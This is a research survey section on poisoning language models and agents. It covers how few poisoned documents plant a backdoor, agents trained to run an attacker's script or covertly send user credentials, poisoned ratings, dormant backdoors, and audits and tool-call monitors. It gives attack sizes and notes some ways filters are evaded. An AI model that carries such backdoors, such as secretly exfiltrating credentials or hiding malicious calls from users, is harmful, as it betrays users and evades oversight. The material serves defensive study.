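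The provider's terms determine which kinds of user data an attacker could use to plant a backdoor. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's account of an overly flattering GPT-4o update as an example of a provider training on feedback from ordinary users. An operator who builds on someone else's model should find out whether the provider trains on chats and ratings by default, whether it uses fine-tuning uploads for anything besides the requested fine-tuning, and what happens to models already trained on a record when a user deletes it.

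### About 250 documents for every model size tested

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, which few attackers could insert. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more documents as the model and its training data grow. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

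The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. With three runs per setting, this made 72 models.

A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a few hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. This behaviour is harmless, and researchers can measure it without first turning the model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

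The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, which gave it no noticeable protection.

A second experiment continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of backdoor samples again mattered much more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. This fits the sharding experiments on images, where the number needed also grew much more slowly than the data.

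In its summary, Anthropic limits the result to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that writing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. The paper accepts that the study makes poisoning more plausible, but not that 250 documents could plant a complex backdoor in a frontier model.

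The figure of 250 documents also counts only those that reached training. Some of the text an attacker posts online is lost when the developer crawls and filters the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a way to measure how much planted text survives these steps. Half a page of random tokens is presumably easier to filter out than fluent prose.

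### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Fine-tuning against the behaviour worked much faster. In a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same kind of backdoor, fine-tuning on 100 German questions answered in English cut the attack success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But these examples directly opposed what the backdoor did, and an operator who doesn't know the attacker's aim can't count on having the right ones.

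In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through a complete training process. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% came from the attacker. They then trained each model, using only clean data, to act as an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The agent was supposed to download and run the attacker's script when the trigger appeared.

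One trigger was a folder path containing a company's name, which could come up in normal work. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent ran the script at least once in 32 attempts. The poisoned documents were written in two ways, and these results are for the stronger one.

| Model size | Ordinary path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
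|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models trained on the same amount of text at the same poisoning rate, so the larger ones evidently learned the rule better or kept it longer. All three scored within one point of a clean model on ordinary benchmarks. The rates for a single attempt are lower than those in the table, but an agent that works for many users gives the attacker many attempts.

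In the main experiment, the attacker supplies 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack. Hu and colleagues report that the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. An operator therefore can't rely on clean post-training to remove a backdoor, though a small attack may leave only a weak one.

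Documents that stated the attacker's rule in plain prose, such as a note about a software change, usually worked better than imitation conversations. A filter that looks for planted chat transcripts would miss the prose documents.

### How many examples a fine-tuning attack needs

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. They varied the size of the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to the results, for a set of $n$ examples with $p$ backdoor samples, is

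$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{p}}.$$

The exponent shrinks quickly towards zero as $p$ grows, and the size of the set then hardly matters. According to the formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 backdoor samples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so these figures are only a guide.

Researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The language-switching backdoor's attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 backdoor samples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number of samples needed also depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and ranged from 20 to 90 in sets of 1,000 examples.

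More complicated behaviour can require more backdoor samples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to send a user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached a certain year, without mentioning it in the reply. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 backdoor samples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 samples. Near that boundary, four runs with almost the same training loss had ASRs ranging from 23% to 99.7%, so an operator can't use the loss to detect the backdoor.

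Unlike a user who contributes data, the attacker in *SilentCall* publishes the model and controls all its training, but the study still helps explain the effect of clean data. When backdoor samples outnumbered clean ones, most models also misbehaved without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easier to notice. When there were at least as many clean samples as backdoor samples, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. In a shared training set, honest users supply those clean samples for the attacker.

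### Poisoned ratings

Attacks on ratings go back at least to 2023, when Rando and Tramèr published *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their trigger was meant to make a model comply with any harmful request. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack failed when the attacker controlled less than about 5% of the preference data. On a service with a million ratings, the attacker would therefore need to control about 50,000 of them.

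Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker with less power and a narrower aim. The attacker is a user who asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a positive rating when it chooses the false one. This user never writes a reply for the training set. The researchers simulated such ratings, mixed them with ordinary feedback and used them to tune a model with 7 billion parameters.

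With 200 bad ratings among 2,000, the model chose the false claim about an invented animal in 65% of two-option questions, up from 5% before. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time without any bad ratings. That rose to 73% when an attacker mixed 100 bad ratings, about 1% of the data, with 10,000 ordinary ones.

These are questions with two answers to choose from, and the attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. For invented facts and false news, the attack had no lasting effect in sets of up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were bad. In a preliminary test with 5,000 bad ratings out of 10,000, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. With 200 bad ratings among 2,000, the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions, perhaps because it only had to favour a pattern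 it could already write.

The training method may also matter. For a second method, direct preference optimisation, Hillel and colleagues report figures of only 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended ones, though they call its results comparable to those of the first.

Anyone who asks about the topic may get the false answer without using a separate trigger, so this is not strictly a backdoor. The operator can therefore check for the attack by grouping ratings by topic and account before training, then asking the new model about topics on which a few accounts left many similar ratings. Matching the exact wording of prompts would be less useful, because the attack worked at least as well when Hillel and colleagues varied the wording.

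If each account is limited to 20 contributions, the quota used earlier for pictures, the counts from these studies give a minimum number of accounts.

| Route and behaviour | Bad examples | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, gibberish | 250 worked, 100 did not | 13 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, replies in German | 50 to 90 | 3 to 5 |
| Fine-tuning an agent, hidden theft of credentials | About 1,000 | 50 |
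| Ratings, false headline in two-option questions | 100 | 5 |

The account counts don't apply to web pages, which have no such quota. For the other routes, they suggest that a quota alone would stop only an attacker who can't get a handful of accounts.

### Clean data that activates a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found backdoor samples that have almost no effect alone but work when mixed with clean examples. In their main experiment, a language model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered 72.0% of Michael's ordinary questions in German and answered other users in English.

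Extra training time does not explain the change, since training for as long on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect. The two models in this experiment were copies of the same original, which seems to be necessary for passing on a trait through unrelated numbers. But Clarke and colleagues found similar effects without such a teacher, including in a small classifier of handwritten digits. When trained on 500 digits, each with a white patch and a false label, it misclassified 9.8% of patched digits from other classes. Adding 9,000 clean digits to the training data raised that share to 60.5%.

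Their explanation starts from an ambiguity. Every backdoor sample contains both the task, continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, the name Michael. The model can attribute the unusual behaviour to either, and training favours the task because it is the more prominent feature. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simplified regression model, the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary prompts with the trigger is

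$$L = \frac{1}{1 + b/n_p + b/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of backdoor samples, $n_c$ is the number of clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the two tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how hard it is to train the language model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With $a = 50$, $b = 1{,}500$ and 5,000 backdoor samples, $L$ is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the similarity between these figures and the measured 0% and 72.0% does not test the formula.

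These clean examples have no trigger. They strengthen the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer by ruling out the task as the cause of that answer, whereas camouflage samples weaken the link.

A trial run on one contributor's upload can therefore falsely reassure an operator. The trial should mix the upload with trusted examples of the same task, because honest users will add such examples to the real training set. Unrelated text is a poor substitute, because the German answers disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions.

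### Camouflage and deletion in language models

Zhang and colleagues introduced the dormant backdoor attack for images, but the reasoning behind it also applies to text. A contributor could adapt it by using conversations that contain the trigger and a normal reply as camouflage.

The closest published work on language models has other aims. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier attacks that added normal examples containing part of the trigger, so that the backdoor would respond only to the whole trigger. Such examples resemble camouflage samples, but they make the backdoor more precise instead of keeping it dormant. In *Forgetting to Forget* (2025), the attacker carries out the unlearning, a process that a contributor does not control. The released model seems to have forgotten the deleted information but reproduces it when the trigger appears.

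Hiding a dormant backdoor may be harder in a language model because the model usually picks its reply at random, according to the probabilities it has learned. With five camouflage samples for each backdoor sample, the earlier estimate $p/(p+c)$ gives the attacker's reply a probability of about 17%. An image classifier that always chose the most likely label would never show the attacker's label at that probability, but a language model would give the attacker's reply at least once in 32 independent attempts with a probability of 99.7%. The estimate was often too high for images, and nobody appears to have tested it on text, but an operator who suspects a trigger should still sample many replies to each prompt.

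Text also tends to exist in several copies. If other people quote or repost the camouflage, deleting the attacker's own copy may leave enough of it to keep the backdoor dormant. Removing duplicates could instead activate the backdoor without any deletion request, because the service may discard most of the camouflage conversations if they resemble each other more than the backdoor samples do. Both possibilities are inferences from the image experiments.

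Later fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but it could also weaken what the model learned from the camouflage samples, and no experiment shows which fades faster.

Retraining a large model for every deleted chat would cost far too much, so a deletion may only take effect when the provider trains its next model. A backdoor that the deleted chats had kept dormant could then become active in that model, long after the deletion request, and the provider would need the deletion log to connect the backdoor to the request. A quick attack is more likely to target a fine-tuning set, because it is small enough to retrain on.

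The effects of approximate unlearning are harder to predict. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) argues that current methods for language models suppress and redirect knowledge instead of erasing it. Using such a method on camouflage samples might activate the hidden backdoor, leave it dormant or damage the model in some other way.

An operator can test whether removing user data activates a hidden backdoor by planting a harmless one in a private copy of its model, such as one that makes the model switch to German after a made-up word. The operator adds conversations that pair the made-up word with English replies and measures how often the copy answers in German, then removes those conversations, retrains and measures again. Half of this work is already part of an ordinary backdoor test. The result would apply to the service's own model and unlearning method,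 unlike results from published image experiments.

### Checking text and tuned models

Records of who sent each example, account quotas and links between accounts all apply directly to text. For the label check, the operator can ask an independent model whether each reply fits its prompt. This should catch a German reply to an English question or an unrequested upload of credentials, but it would not flag the number lists of Clarke and colleagues. They suggest removing features that identify the source of an example, such as a distinctive template, before mixing data, though they have not tested this.

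Searching text for a repeated string is simpler than matching patches across pictures. Another method looks for tokens that are improbable in context. Souly and colleagues note that this can produce false alarms because real text also contains many unusual tokens. It should also work poorly against a trigger like the ordinary folder path. The gradient filter *GradSentry* is another option, but an attack that depends on clean data from other contributors could get past any filter that examines each upload separately.

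Audits of finished models find some attacks. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) first shortlists the tasks that an attacker may have poisoned in a fine-tuned model, then tests text that the model generates for them. In three runs, it identified the correct task for 53 to 56 of 108 poisoned models. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When the researchers specified the task to test, the second step detected 45 to 49 of the 53 poisoned models whose backdoors had an attack success rate of at least 60%. At the lowest of three poisoning levels, the full audit found only 11 or 12 of 36 poisoned models.

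The audit's outcome for 14 of the poisoned models changed from run to run because the generated text differed. An operator could repeat the audit and investigate any model it flags more than once. A clean result does little to rule out a small attack, and a dormant backdoor would probably be at least as hard to find.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested ways to detect backdoors in models that use tools. Alignment benchmarks didn't distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones. Sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely replies more common, revealed the backdoor because the model sometimes made the malicious call without the trigger. This might also help detect a dormant backdoor, but they did not test one.

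They also built a monitor that checks each tool call before the agent carries it out. A small classifier screens every call and passes the most suspicious to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The monitor caught every malicious call and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. All the malicious calls contained the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch others.

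A monitor of this kind examines what the agent is about to do, so it doesn't depend on whether the backdoor was dormant when the operator tested the model. This makes it a useful addition for any service that retrains after deletions. It doesn't protect against a false answer or insecure code in an ordinary reply, which the operator would still have to look for in the training data and in samples of the model's output.
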